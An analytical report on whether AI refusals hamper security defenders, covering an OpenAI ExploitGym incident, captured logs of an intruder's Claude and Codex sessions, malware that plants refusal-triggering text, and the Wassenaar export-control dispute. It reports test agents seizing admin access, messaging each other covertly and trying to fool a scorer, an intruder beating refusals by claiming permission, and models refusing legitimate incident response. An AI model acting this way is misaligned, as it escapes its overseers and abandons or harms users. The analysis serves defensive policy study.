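Events at OpenAI show what can happen when responders do not establish the full extent of an intrusion, although refusals played no part in them. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after Artifactory had crashed, they discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. Staff took Artifactory offline and blocked the flaws they had found, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that agents were using it to pass messages to each other. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way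 to exchange messages and had begun the activity that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. On 19 July, agents running a different model used a signing key left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access to Artifactory. A responder who cannot get malware decoded could miss a leftover key in the same way.

Scoping also helps a company work out whom to warn. On 16 July Hugging Face could not yet say whether the intruders had reached partner or customer data. OpenAI contacted it on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests after its own alerts on 19 July. By 20 July Hugging Face had found a clue to the intruders' origin, and it told OpenAI that day that the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server appeared in its investigation. If Hugging Face had recognised the address a few days sooner, OpenAI might have stopped the tests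 earlier. The published accounts do not establish when Hugging Face first saw the address, so they give no reason to blame the refusals for the delay.

### Hugging Face's lessons and the replies

Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and test, before an incident, a capable model that they can run on their own machines. It said that a provider's filter cannot lock responders out of such a model, and that the attacker's data and any stolen credentials stay inside the organisation. Keeping that data inside would matter even if hosted models never refused, because a responder who sends logs to a provider may also be sending working passwords. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a guide published on Hugging Face's site four days later, gives practical instructions.

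The company added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and said it was passing its experience on to the providers. Its co-founder Clément Delangue went further on X, writing that all defenders need more powerful models "without restrictions, especially open ones". The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless Delangue meant only that unrestricted models should exist alongside restricted ones.

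Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on the platform in July whose labels indicated that their safeguards had been removed. That interest is a reason to be cautious about the remedy Hugging Face recommends, but a weaker reason to doubt its account of the refusals, since others have described similar ones. Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, told SC Media about having "hit the same wall", and still used the older Claude Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models increasingly blocked legitimate analysis.

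AsiaOne reported that OpenAI, when asked whether its safeguards were hindering security work, pointed to its post of 21 July. In the post, OpenAI said it had brought Hugging Face into Trusted Access for Cyber, its verified access scheme, and encouraged other defenders to apply. Anthropic did not immediately respond to the same question. Hugging Face had not named Claude at that point.

The scheme already existed when the agents broke in, so Hugging Face could have applied beforehand, but OpenAI admitted the company only after the intrusion. Earlier admission would not have changed how Claude treated the responders' requests, so it would have helped only if they had used OpenAI's models. Anthropic was also accepting applications that month for exemptions from its cybersecurity blocks on Opus, but it is unclear whether Hugging Face had applied or whether an exemption would have covered Fable.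 A company that shares AI models for a living is more likely than most to have heard of these schemes, so an ordinary victim would probably be no better prepared.

Outside experts disagreed more about the remedy than about the problem. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting researcher at King's College London, told AsiaOne that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers can still get capable models creates an "asymmetric disadvantage", and he expected the gap to widen as open models improve. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, accepted that the restrictions gave Chinese competitors an opening but opposed simply removing them. Kothari wanted providers to control who receives which capabilities instead of applying one refusal policy to everyone. noze drew a more immediate lesson, that an incident plan should name a substitute model to use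 when the usual one refuses.

### An unusual attacker

When Hugging Face described its "asymmetry problem", it did not know what model the attacker was using. It guessed that the model was either a hosted one that someone had tricked into helping or an open-weight one without restrictions, and observed that no usage policy bound the attacker in either case. That observation was correct, but both guesses were wrong, because the agents ran on OpenAI's own models, inside OpenAI, with the usual safeguards deliberately reduced. The security company ThreatDown pointed out that weaker safeguards made the attack possible, while safeguards on another company's models obstructed the response.

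Criminals could not have rented these models in that condition, so the incident is poor evidence that attackers can get comparable help elsewhere. It may even count in favour of safeguards. OpenAI's own judgement, reached after the fact, was that the system-level protections on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe.

METR read the agents' messages and reasoning and concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hugging Face and OpenAI had first described the attack as an attempt to steal the benchmark's solutions. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

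On either reading, the agents had little reason to do damage. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, told Forlini that they had made every destructive call to the cloud provider's systems in a test mode that simulates an action without carrying it out. A ransomware gang would not hold back in this way. If a refusal delayed the defenders for hours, the gang could use that time to encrypt backups or sell stolen passwords, so similar refusals could harm other victims much more than they harmed Hugging Face.

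In another respect, the case may overstate how much responders need AI. Hundreds of agents working together left far more evidence than a human typing commands would, and a team could read a few hundred commands without a model. However, OpenAI expects incidents like this to become more common. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that AI agents sharply increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret".

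The only evidence of the refusals is Hugging Face's own account. METR studied the agents but did not examine the incident response, and noze noted that no independent forensic analysis had yet confirmed the company's report. Anthropic's records of the blocked requests could show what triggered its safeguards and how long the responders tried before giving up.

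## What attackers use: the captured logs of a hacker's AI sessions

The asymmetry argument assumes that attackers can get the help they need despite refusals. The Hugging Face intrusion is a poor test of this because the models behind it ran inside OpenAI with reduced safeguards. The best public record of an ordinary intruder comes from OALABS Research. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published in June 2026, analyzes more than 1,000 sessions with two AI coding agents.

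The intruder used Anthropic's Claude Code and, to a lesser extent, OpenAI's Codex. Both are agents, programs that let a model run commands on a computer. The intruder had broken into a server owned by a friend of the researchers and was using it as a staging host for attacks on other machines. The owner downloaded the intruder's working files before cleaning the server. Because the agents ran on the server, those files included the intruder's prompts, the tools the agents used, the models' reasoning and any policy violations raised during the sessions.

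### What the agents did and refused

The files documented breaches of at least 14 companies, and Claude did most of the work. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the intruder preferred to give vague orders such as "recon this". Claude then found exposed services, identified likely flaws, wrote exploits, tested the access and copied out data and passwords. It also drafted a report on each successful break-in, estimating the stolen data's value. According to VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft*, the intruder used Codex mainly to research the market for stolen access and to check suspicious processes on their own machines.

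The researchers counted nine policy violations from Claude and one from Codex, less than one per hundred sessions. The count probably leaves out some refusals. VPNCentral reports that Codex declined to scan live targets without authorisation, to browse the dark web and to print an API key, the secret code that lets software use a service. One recorded violation is unlikely to cover all three, so Codex probably declined some of them in its ordinary answers.

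Most of the violations came when the intruder asked how to make money from the data. Both models often identified selling stolen data as unlikely to be part of a legitimate security test, but by then Claude had already helped with the break-ins and the theft. The intruder usually got past a refusal by claiming to have permission and rewording the request, which seems to have taken little more than another prompt each time. The intruder eventually obtained a list of options that included extortion and selling access. The logs don't confirm that the intruder ever made money, but nothing suggests that refusals prevented this.

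The researchers were investigating attacks that Claude had helped carry out. When they used Claude to build a program for reading the logs, its safeguards blocked them several times for policy violations. They give no rate, so it is impossible to say whether Claude blocked them more often than it blocked the intruder.

The intruder used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which were at least one generation old by the time of the report. In a note, an OALABS Research editor, who is a reverse engineer, opposes changes that would wrongly flag more legitimate security testing. The editor expects less restrictive models, such as Kimi from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could do the same work, but the report includes no test of this.

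The case is also limited evidence about current filters because the models were older. Most of the newer hosted models that Saebo and colleagues tested refused every risky request, but none was tested against an intruder who kept trying.

### Stolen accounts and keys

The intruder was using a Claude installation stolen from a software developer who designed websites on a rented server. An attacker compromised that server on 2 February 2026 and two weeks later copied its contents, including Claude, to another machine. The intruder's files also held other stolen installations, which suggests that taking over other people's agents was routine. Banning the developer's account would have locked out the developer, while the intruder could have switched to another stolen installation.

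Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a market in stolen access to AI models. Thieves collect API keys and login sessions from public code, mobile apps and infected computers. They often sell these through brokers to fraudulent resellers, who replace each key when its allowance runs out. The victim pays for the buyer's attacks, which run under the victim's name.

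In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think tanks, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. The campaign relied entirely on stolen keys. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

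Some groups have also tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. A stolen account is more useful to an attacker if the provider has relaxed refusals for its owner, so any verified access scheme has to guard against account theft.

### What providers caught and what bans achieved

Anthropic disrupted every operation in its report, but often after the attackers had done serious damage. The ShinyHunters affiliates stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider. In another attack, they took about three hours to turn a single stolen developer credential into full control of a company's cloud systems. A ban weeks later does not help a company breached within hours. Anthropic gives few detection dates, so its usual delay is unknown. It also chose the cases for being notable, which may leave out attackers it stopped early.

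The misuse had grown more serious over the previous year. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including ones behind scams and influence operations as well as cyberattacks. OpenAI saw attackers using AI to speed up old methods, without gaining new offensive abilities from its models. A month later, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group that used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. By September 2026, Anthropic had found every class of attacker it investigated using AI in this way.

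The attackers in Anthropic's later cases still mostly use familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices, but AI agents now do much of the work. A Russian espionage group had agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until it was no longer detected. Chinese-speaking operators had Claude search network appliances for unknown flaws, and one of their automated workflows turned up more than a dozen possible flaws in one month.

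Bans take away attackers' accounts, but many attackers can replace them. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ban on accounts that appeared to belong to Russian-speaking criminals, who were developing password stealers and a program for controlling other people's computers. The same month, OpenAI reported that the attackers it banned increasingly appeared to use several AI models, and that a likely Russian influence operation had returned after an earlier ban.

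Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes two groups linked to China that prepared to keep working if they lost an account. One tried to automate opening new accounts, and the other pooled accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTSPY, Android malware that uses Gemini to operate a victim's phone, but the malware's operators had designed it so they could replace its Gemini keys remotely.

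### Models without a provider's filters

An attacker can also respond to a refusal by changing models. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 study by the networking company Cisco's security research group, Talos, draws on AI logs that attackers accidentally left exposed. One Spanish-speaking attacker was looking for flaws in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The attacker spent a long time trying to persuade a model to help, then switched to an uncensored one, which did the work without refusing. The attacker's agent then copied one app's database, with records of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets.

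A provider cannot block requests that go to another company's model. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that, for the first time, it had found an attacker with an exploit that AI had probably helped to develop for a previously unknown flaw. Criminals planned to use the exploit in a mass attack, which Google may have prevented by finding it first. Google did not believe the criminals had used Gemini, its own model.

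Testing a hosted model at its default settings measures refusals as well as skill, which makes it hard to tell how far open-weight models trail the best hosted ones at hacking. Claude Fable 5 refused every hacking puzzle that Kassianik and colleagues gave it, so its result does not show how many it could have solved. For the same reason, the open-weight models' higher completion rate in Saebo and colleagues' tests does not prove that they were more capable.

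Many attackers don't need the best model. Opus 4.5 was good enough for a low-skilled intruder to breach 14 companies. By July 2026, anyone could download GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used in its investigation. Reports cited by Fortune rated it about equal overall to Opus 4.8, which is newer than Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2 may still be worse at hacking, but if those reports are roughly right, an intruder with similar needs and the hardware to run it could probably have used it instead of a hosted model.

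Even so, Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers in the Talos study relied mostly on closed models, whatever their level of skill. The sample may overstate this preference, because applications used with hosted models leave logs of users' prompts behind. If the preference is real, hosted models may be better or more convenient, or their refusals may have been too weak to drive attackers away. Cisco Talos found that most attackers could get a model to comply without sophisticated techniques.

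### Malware written to make a model refuse

Some attackers have tried to trigger refusals in defenders' AI tools. ESET's *GuardBreaker* describes a malicious script that UAC-0099, a group aligned with Russia, used against a target in Ukraine. The group had added a comment with a decoy request of a kind that AI models are known to decline. The comment has no effect when the script runs, but an AI scanner reading the file might refuse to continue before reaching the malicious code.

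SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a more elaborate attempt in Mac malware that SentinelLABS links to North Korea. The malware contains 38 fake system messages designed to make an AI analysis tool abort its work, cut it short or refuse. SentinelLABS also cites Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through software packages, whose leaked code included a string intended to stop Claude Code from analysing it.

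Neither ESET nor SentinelLABS reports that the planted text stopped a real defender's analysis. In *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, Schneier (2026) says a similar trick mainly threatens poorly designed systems that feed a file to a model without marking it as untrusted. Conventional tools that look for known patterns or suspicious behaviour still work.

The danger is greatest when an automated system stops when a model refuses. ESET recommends running further checks when a model gives no answer, and not relying on a single model to decide whether code is safe. A responder who sees the refusal can switch to another tool, but attackers can easily cause false refusals by planting text, and a stricter filter could make this trick more effective.

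### Which attackers refusals hold back

Refusals slow some beginners. One attacker in the logs that Cisco Talos studied seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs and wanted software to flood targets with traffic from them. The model built a basic version, then began to object as the purpose became clearer. The attacker did not understand the code and had to argue with the model to get it fixed. Other novices, who were looking for flaws in companies' systems, were often asked to prove they had permission. By contrast, the operators of a more advanced automated system compromised a series of targets, mostly in Southeast Asia, with little or no sign of a refusal.

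The intruder in the OALABS case was also inexperienced, so skill is not the only factor. How early a model recognises what the work is for probably matters as much as skill. Claude raised most of its objections after the theft, when they could no longer protect the victims.

Attackers who use hosted models also leave evidence with the provider. Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, and it shares findings from its investigations with authorities and other companies. The OALABS intruder asked Claude to edit a CV that included a full name, location and education history, and the logs of that request were on the compromised server. An agent running an open-weight model could have left similar logs there, but no AI provider would have had a copy.

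Safeguards seem to have worked best at keeping attackers away from the most capable models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. One Russian-speaking criminal stole an AI vendor's keys, then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. The attacker tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic can only report the misuse it detects, and Fable 5 appears to have been available for only the last few months of the period.

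The premise that attackers can get comparable help therefore holds for state-backed groups and organised criminals whose work requires no more than an older hosted model or a good open-weight one. They can replace accounts, buy stolen keys and switch models, so a refusal does little to stop them. The premise also held for a persistent amateur using the hosted models of early 2026, although newer filters might have blocked more of that intruder's work. It is much weaker for beginners who depend on one model and cannot repair what it builds. On the evidence up to August 2026, it does not hold for attackers who need the most capable hosted models.

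## The Wassenaar dispute over intrusion software, 2013 to 2022

A decade before AI companies faced a similar problem, export-control officials wanted to restrict software for breaking into computers without hindering the people who defend those computers. Their first attempt, in 2013, could have required a responder to get a government licence before sending evidence from an attack to a colleague abroad. Security researchers objected, and a revised version did not take effect in the United States until March 2022.

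### Spyware sales and the 2013 controls

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that coordinate controls on exports of weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It had 41 members in 2015 and 42 by the end of 2017. The members revise their lists of controlled items by consensus each December. A change to the lists binds companies only once a national government writes it into law, and each government decides for itself whether to grant export licences.

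In the early 2010s, companies were selling governments software for secretly taking over computers and phones. According to Just Security, the parent company of one such product, FinFisher, marketed it to secret police agencies as a way to install spyware through weaknesses in software updates. The digital rights group Access Now names FinFisher and products from the company Hacking Team as examples of what the new controls targeted. In joint comments to the US government, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2015) and other campaign groups cited a wide range of evidence that such exports helped repressive governments abuse human rights.

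The United Kingdom proposed the control on these tools. According to Privacy International's *International Agreement Reached Controlling Export Of Mass And Intrusive Surveillance Technology*, the British proposal called them "Advanced Persistent Threat Software", and the term that replaced it, "intrusion software", echoed the marketing of FinFisher and its competitors. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes*, dated 4 December 2013, lists three new entries for intrusion software: 4.A.5 for equipment, 4.D.4 for software and 4.E.1.c for technology, meaning technical know-how. The members also added a control on systems that monitor internet traffic on a national scale, which caused much less argument.

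Software must meet two conditions to count as intrusion software. It must be "specially designed or modified" to "avoid detection by 'monitoring tools'", such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat "protective countermeasures", such as sandboxes. It must also either extract or alter data, or change a program's "standard execution path" so that the program runs instructions supplied from outside. A typical exploit meets both conditions. The definition exempts debuggers and reverse-engineering tools.

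The controls covered the technology for developing intrusion software, and equipment and software for its "generation, operation or delivery" or for communicating with it, but not intrusion software itself. The drafters were aiming at the programs a spyware company uses to prepare a copy for each target and to send commands to those copies. *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security Research … At Risk* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014) gives the apparent reason for this indirect approach: a control on malware itself would have stopped researchers from exchanging samples. The drafters had therefore considered defenders from the start, but had assumed that defenders needed to exchange only samples.

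### Sending a captured exploit abroad

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export licences, proposed its version of the controls on 20 May 2015. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) would have required a licence to export these items to any country except Canada. Almost the only other exception was for exports by or for the US government.

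Suppose a responder at a bank in New York is investigating a live intrusion. On one server, the responder finds a zero-day exploit, which targets a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The responder also finds the program that the intruder used to deliver the exploit and send commands to infected machines. The responder writes notes on how the exploit defeats the server's protections and how to build a working copy, so that others can test their own systems. The bank's London office runs the same software, so the responder wants to send the exploit, the program and the notes to a colleague there.

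The exploit alone would not have needed a licence, because it was intrusion software and the entries covered only related items. The intruder's delivery program would have needed one under the software entry. The responder's notes probably would have too, since the Bureau wrote that controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". Publishing the notes would have exempted them from the regulations, but a bank cannot publish instructions for a working zero-day exploit while someone is using it.

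The line between the exploit and the delivery program was also unclear. Some malware breaks into a machine and then sends commands to other malware, so a single file could be both uncontrolled intrusion software and a controlled tool. The 2015 proposal had no rule for such a file. The Bureau later treated it as intrusion software, which favoured the exporter.

The Bureau promised to treat exports to US companies' subsidiaries and to contractual partners in allied countries favourably, so the bank could have expected approval to be likely for most items. However, the Bureau also announced a "policy of presumptive denial" for items with zero-day or rootkit capabilities (a rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a machine), with no exception for evidence from an attack. The delivery program in this example supported a zero-day exploit, so the Bureau would have presumed that its export should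 be refused.

The application itself posed problems. The Bureau estimated that the standard form would take 58 minutes to complete, not including the wait for a decision. Applicants also had to describe the item's functions and, if asked, supply parts of its source code, which a responder would not usually have for an intruder's program.

Even sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague in the same room might have required a licence, because US law can treat giving such technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. The law firm Alston & Bird (2015) observed that companies exchanged this kind of information every day to keep up with new threats. It warned that they might need licences even to work with their own affiliates or with partners in the closest allied countries.

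The Bureau acknowledged that it did not know what effect the rule would have. It had no legal duty to consult the public, but it asked companies how many more licences they would need and whether the rule would harm "legitimate vulnerability research" or their ability to protect networks.

### What the critics objected to

Bratus and colleagues had already argued in October 2014 that the definition covered ordinary building blocks of software. Their main example was Detours, a Microsoft library that intercepts a running program and changes what it does next. Developers use it to fix security flaws without restarting the program. They also cited BlackICE, an early personal firewall that installed itself by changing how Windows ran. Microsoft similarly objected in its own comments that making existing code do something new is the essence of software development.

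These examples are weaker than they first appear, because changing a program's execution path satisfies only half of the definition. The software must also have been specially designed to evade monitoring or defeat protections, which is not the obvious purpose of either Detours or a firewall. But a company's lawyers would still have had to decide what "specially designed" meant for every such tool, and the company could have broken the law if they were wrong.

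Bratus and colleagues had a stronger argument about the tools and methods used to find flaws and test whether they are exploitable. They accepted that researchers could still exchange malware samples, but argued that defenders also need to exchange these tools and methods. In one such method, automatic exploit generation, a program searches for a flaw and builds a working exploit, so that developers know which flaws to fix first. The 2013 entries covered tools of this kind. Microsoft likewise pointed out that defenders may want to build new attack tools to prepare for new kinds of attack.

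Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, meaning software that secretly sends out data it did not create. Spyware is of little use unless it sends data back, so the control would have covered FinFisher but not exploits or most research tools. It would also have missed tools built only to break in or destroy. They spent much of the proposal explaining why it would not cover advertising, web cookies and phone apps.

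Google objected in July 2015 that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, and argued that nobody should need a licence to report a flaw to get it fixed. Katie Moussouris, who had created Microsoft's first programmes for paying researchers to report flaws, also campaigned against the proposal. She was concerned that people in different countries have to work together on a flaw before attackers exploit it, which leaves no time for licensing.

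The Bureau of Industry and Security received almost 300 comments, and its *Information Security Controls* (2021) sorts the main complaints into three groups. Many commenters thought the entries were too broad and described the intended targets inaccurately. Many objected to the burden of licensing legitimate security work, and many feared that the control on technology could cripple research. The Export Compliance Training Institute's *Cyber surveillance export control reform in the United States update* reports the same fear for "white hat" researchers, who look for flaws to get them fixed.

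Much of this opposition came from companies that would have had to pay to comply, but some supporters of the controls shared their concerns. Privacy International had campaigned against spyware exports, yet it wrote in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* that the proposal lacked strong and clear protections for security research. EFF and its co-signatories also wanted the Bureau to narrow the rule so it would not harm research and testing tools.

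### The regulators' reply

The Bureau of Industry and Security answered that critics had confused the definition of intrusion software with the control itself, and repeated this in its guide to the revised rule, *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022). An exploit may be intrusion software, but intrusion software is not on the control list, so a researcher can send an exploit to a foreign software maker without a licence. The controls also don't cover information about the discovery of a flaw. Access Now agreed that the rules had been poorly understood, and attributed this partly to the definition being separate from the list of controlled items.

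The reply is correct about the exploit in the New York example, but it does not apply to the delivery program or the notes, which the 2015 proposal covered. Some critics misread the text and wrote that the government would require a license for every exploit. Others correctly saw a threat to the exchange of tools and methods, and the Bureau's own description of "proprietary research" supported their reading.

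By 2021 the Bureau had conceded that the comments "revealed serious issues concerning scope and implementation". It had also dropped the idea of correcting the proposal domestically. The faults were in the text that all the Wassenaar members had agreed to, so the US government went back to them to renegotiate it.

### Effects on research and events

The American proposal never took effect, so it could not have delayed any licence applications. Other Wassenaar members, including Japan, had already written the 2013 entries into law. The best-known consequence came in September 2015, when Hewlett-Packard withdrew from running Mobile Pwn2Own, a contest planned for Tokyo that November. Contestants break into phones, and the organisers pass the exploits to the manufacturers so they can fix the flaws. Hewlett-Packard blamed the difficulty of getting import and export licences in real time in countries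 that followed the Wassenaar lists.

The contest returned to Tokyo the following year, before the members had agreed on any exclusion for researchers. The disruption was real but short, and at least one organiser found a way to work within the rules. It resulted from a company's own decision, not a government ban. Harm from such decisions is hard to count, because a researcher who decides not to send a file leaves no record of a refused licence.

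Most of the other evidence from this period consists of forecasts. Google, for example, which opposed the rule, estimated that it would need tens of thousands of licences, but nobody could test that estimate. There is no documented case of a licensing requirement delaying the response to a live intrusion.

### The 2017 exclusions

US negotiators, with Moussouris among their technical experts, sought changes at Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017. The main result was that members added notes excluding "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the technology entry (Wassenaar Arrangement, *Summary of Changes*, 7 December 2017).

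Vulnerability disclosure means identifying a flaw, reporting it, or analysing it with others in order to get it fixed. Cyber incident response means "exchanging necessary information on a cybersecurity incident". In both cases, the other party must be a person or organisation "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", meaning repairing the flaw or dealing with the incident.

These definitions depend on the recipient's job and the purpose of the exchange. Notes on an exploit are exempt from the control if they go to someone who has to repair the damage, but not if they go to someone who is merely curious. The sender does not need permission in advance, but a further note preserves the authorities' right to check afterwards that the exchange qualified.

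The members also excluded software that only provides updates, as long as the system's owner or administrator authorises the update and the result is not itself intrusion software or a controlled tool. Without this exclusion, an ordinary updater could look like a controlled tool, because it too delivers outside instructions to a computer and changes how its programs run.

A third change put "command and control" in place of "operation" and "communication with" in the equipment and software entries. The old wording could have covered a defender's program that contacts malware on infected machines to shut it down. The new wording describes an attacker's control system more closely. The Bureau's 2021 rule lists this among the changes published in December 2017, but it seems to be older. The official list for 2017 shows no change to the equipment entry, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's slides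 titled *Changes made to the lists 2012-2016* already contain the new wording.

The security press welcomed the result. In *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*, Grooten (2017) thought it made sense for the arrangement to cover digital weapons, and reported that the changes would protect the reporting of flaws and the dismantling of botnets, networks of infected computers under one attacker's control. In *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, Hinck (2018) credited the United States with negotiating the exceptions.

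The repair was only partial because the two exclusions applied to technology, not to software or equipment. The New York responder could now have sent the notes to London, but the intruder's delivery program was still on the list, and each government had to decide how to treat it. The members also kept the definition of intrusion software, although Bratus and colleagues had asked to replace it. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, still found many ambiguities in attempts to define cyber weapons rigorously.

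### License Exception ACE

The United States took almost four more years to adopt the revised controls. The Bureau published its new rule on 21 October 2021 with a planned start date of 19 January 2022. The controls took effect on 7 March 2022, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export controls on cybersecurity items revised*.

The rule put the delivery and control tools on the US list but created a standing permission to export them, called License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). Exporters who meet its conditions can use it without applying for a licence or filing any paperwork. The Bureau wrote that the exception was needed to avoid impeding legitimate research and incident response.

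ACE's limits depend on the country, whether the recipient is a government body, and the intended use. It uses several country lists. Groups E:1 and E:2 contain embargoed countries. Group D, which includes China, contains countries that raise concerns about national security or the spread of weapons, or that are under arms embargoes. The table shows how the limits apply to a responder who wants to share an intruder's delivery program during an incident.

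| Recipient | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in an embargoed country | Yes |
| Government body of a country in group D | Yes, with narrow exceptions for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan |
| Private organisation in a D:1 or D:5 country, such as China | No, if it is responsible for dealing with the incident |
| Anyone else | No |

In every case, the exporter loses the permission if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item to attack or spy on a system without its owner's authorisation.

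The responder in New York can now send everything to London without a licence. The exploit is still outside the controls, the notes fall under the 2017 exclusion, and ACE covers the delivery program. The responder could also send all three to a private company in Shanghai that was cleaning the bank's servers there.

The answer changes if the company in Shanghai belongs partly to the state. For this purpose, a government body includes a telephone company, electricity supplier, airline or airport in which a government controls at least 25% of the votes or can appoint most of the board. The responder could still send the notes, because the exclusion for technology applies to every type of recipient, but would need a licence to send the delivery program, even during an attack. A responder who discovers that an intruder is also inside a foreign airport's network would have to find out who owns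 the airport before sending the program.

In one of the Bureau's examples, a responder plans to train the security team of a corporate partner in a D:1 country. The responder may share controlled tools with that team, but the training requires a licence if the partner also invites officials from its government or consultants who work for them.

The two exclusions do not apply if the recipient has no responsibility for fixing the flaw or handling the incident, so sharing for general research gets less protection than incident response. An American researcher who wanted to send unpublished methods for building an exploit to an independent researcher in China would probably need a licence, unless the work counted as fundamental research intended for publication. Most everyday warnings do not involve controlled technology, so a company can name a vulnerable product, describe an attacker's tactics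 or tell a victim about a break-in without relying on any exception.

The Bureau revised the rule on 26 May 2022. It defined government bodies in more detail and excluded banks, insurers, medical institutions and the foreign subsidiaries of US companies. According to Global Compliance News' *BIS updates license exceptions related to cybersecurity items* (2022), the Bureau also narrowed the exception for sending "digital artifacts" to government bodies in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan. Digital artifacts are software or information found on a system that shows how someone used or compromised it. Exporters could now send them only to police and judicial bodies in those countries, for investigations and prosecutions. A separate exception still allows exporters to share controlled tools with those countries' national incident response teams.

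The Bureau also closed a loophole. Many tools for testing a network's defences contain encryption, so exporters could use an older encryption exception that lacked ACE's ban on unauthorised attacks. Mondaq's *BIS revises export controls on cybersecurity items used for malicious cyber activity* explains that the Bureau copied the ban into the older exception. The version of ACE in force in August 2026 still dated from May 2022, according to eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*.

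### Costs and benefits of the revised rule

The Bureau forecast in 2021 that the new rule would lead to about 170 extra licence applications a year. At about half an hour and $15 each, the paperwork would cost US exporters $2,520 in total. The forecast is far smaller than Google's estimate for the 2015 proposal, although the two figures are for different rules and Google's covered only one company.

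The forecast covers the time taken to fill in forms, but not the legal advice, waiting and abandoned exchanges that made up most of what critics had feared. It is also partly guesswork, because the Bureau based 120 of the applications on past shipments but estimated the other 50 by assuming that 0.03% of shipments under the new entries would need a licence. Even so, an exception that requires no form should have removed much of the burden on ordinary exchanges between allies.

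Lawyers were less confident that ACE would be useful. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) acknowledged that it could permit exports to most countries, but called it "highly fact-specific" and useful only for a narrow subset of transactions. That seems too pessimistic for the bank in New York, since London is an easy case, but it is fair for an organisation whose partners include state-owned companies in group D.

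There is even less evidence that the controls helped. They were meant to keep spyware from repressive governments, and a government body in China now needs a licence to receive American tools for controlling intrusion software. But the licence requirement does not show how many sales it prevented, or whether buyers went to suppliers in other countries. The dispute did settle that someone repairing the damage from an attack should not need a licence to learn how the attack worked, but not how to define attack software without including defensive tools.

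### Why a filter is harder to repair than a law

The exclusions protect incident response by name and require no advance approval, which AI companies might want to copy. They work because the authorities can usually find the exporter. An exporter who lies about a shipment's purpose risks punishment, so the government can accept the claim now and check it later. The intruder in the OALABS logs also claimed to have permission, but was using a stolen Claude installation and had little to fear from lying.

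A law also differs from a filter in that people can choose to break it. The 2015 proposal would have made it illegal to send the delivery program without a licence, but a responder facing a disaster could still have emailed it and defended the decision afterwards. A safeguard classifier blocks the answer immediately, so the responder does not have that choice.

This difference is smaller for cautious organisations. Hewlett-Packard gave up a contest because of what the law might require, which had much the same effect as a block. A licensing rule is also harder to avoid, because it applies whatever software the responder uses. Hugging Face could get around Claude's refusals by switching to GLM-5.2, but changing email provider would not have removed the need for a licence.

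Critics of the Wassenaar text could also point to particular words, such as "communication with", explain which defensive work those words would restrict, and propose replacements. Governments took until 2022 to agree on changes to the 2013 text and apply them in the United States. An AI company can adjust a filter much faster, but responders cannot see the threshold or training examples behind a refusal, so they have to infer the rule from the requests the filter blocks. The US government applied export controls to AI models themselves in its June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the filters inside those models remained Anthropic's own.

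## Legal exemptions for security researchers

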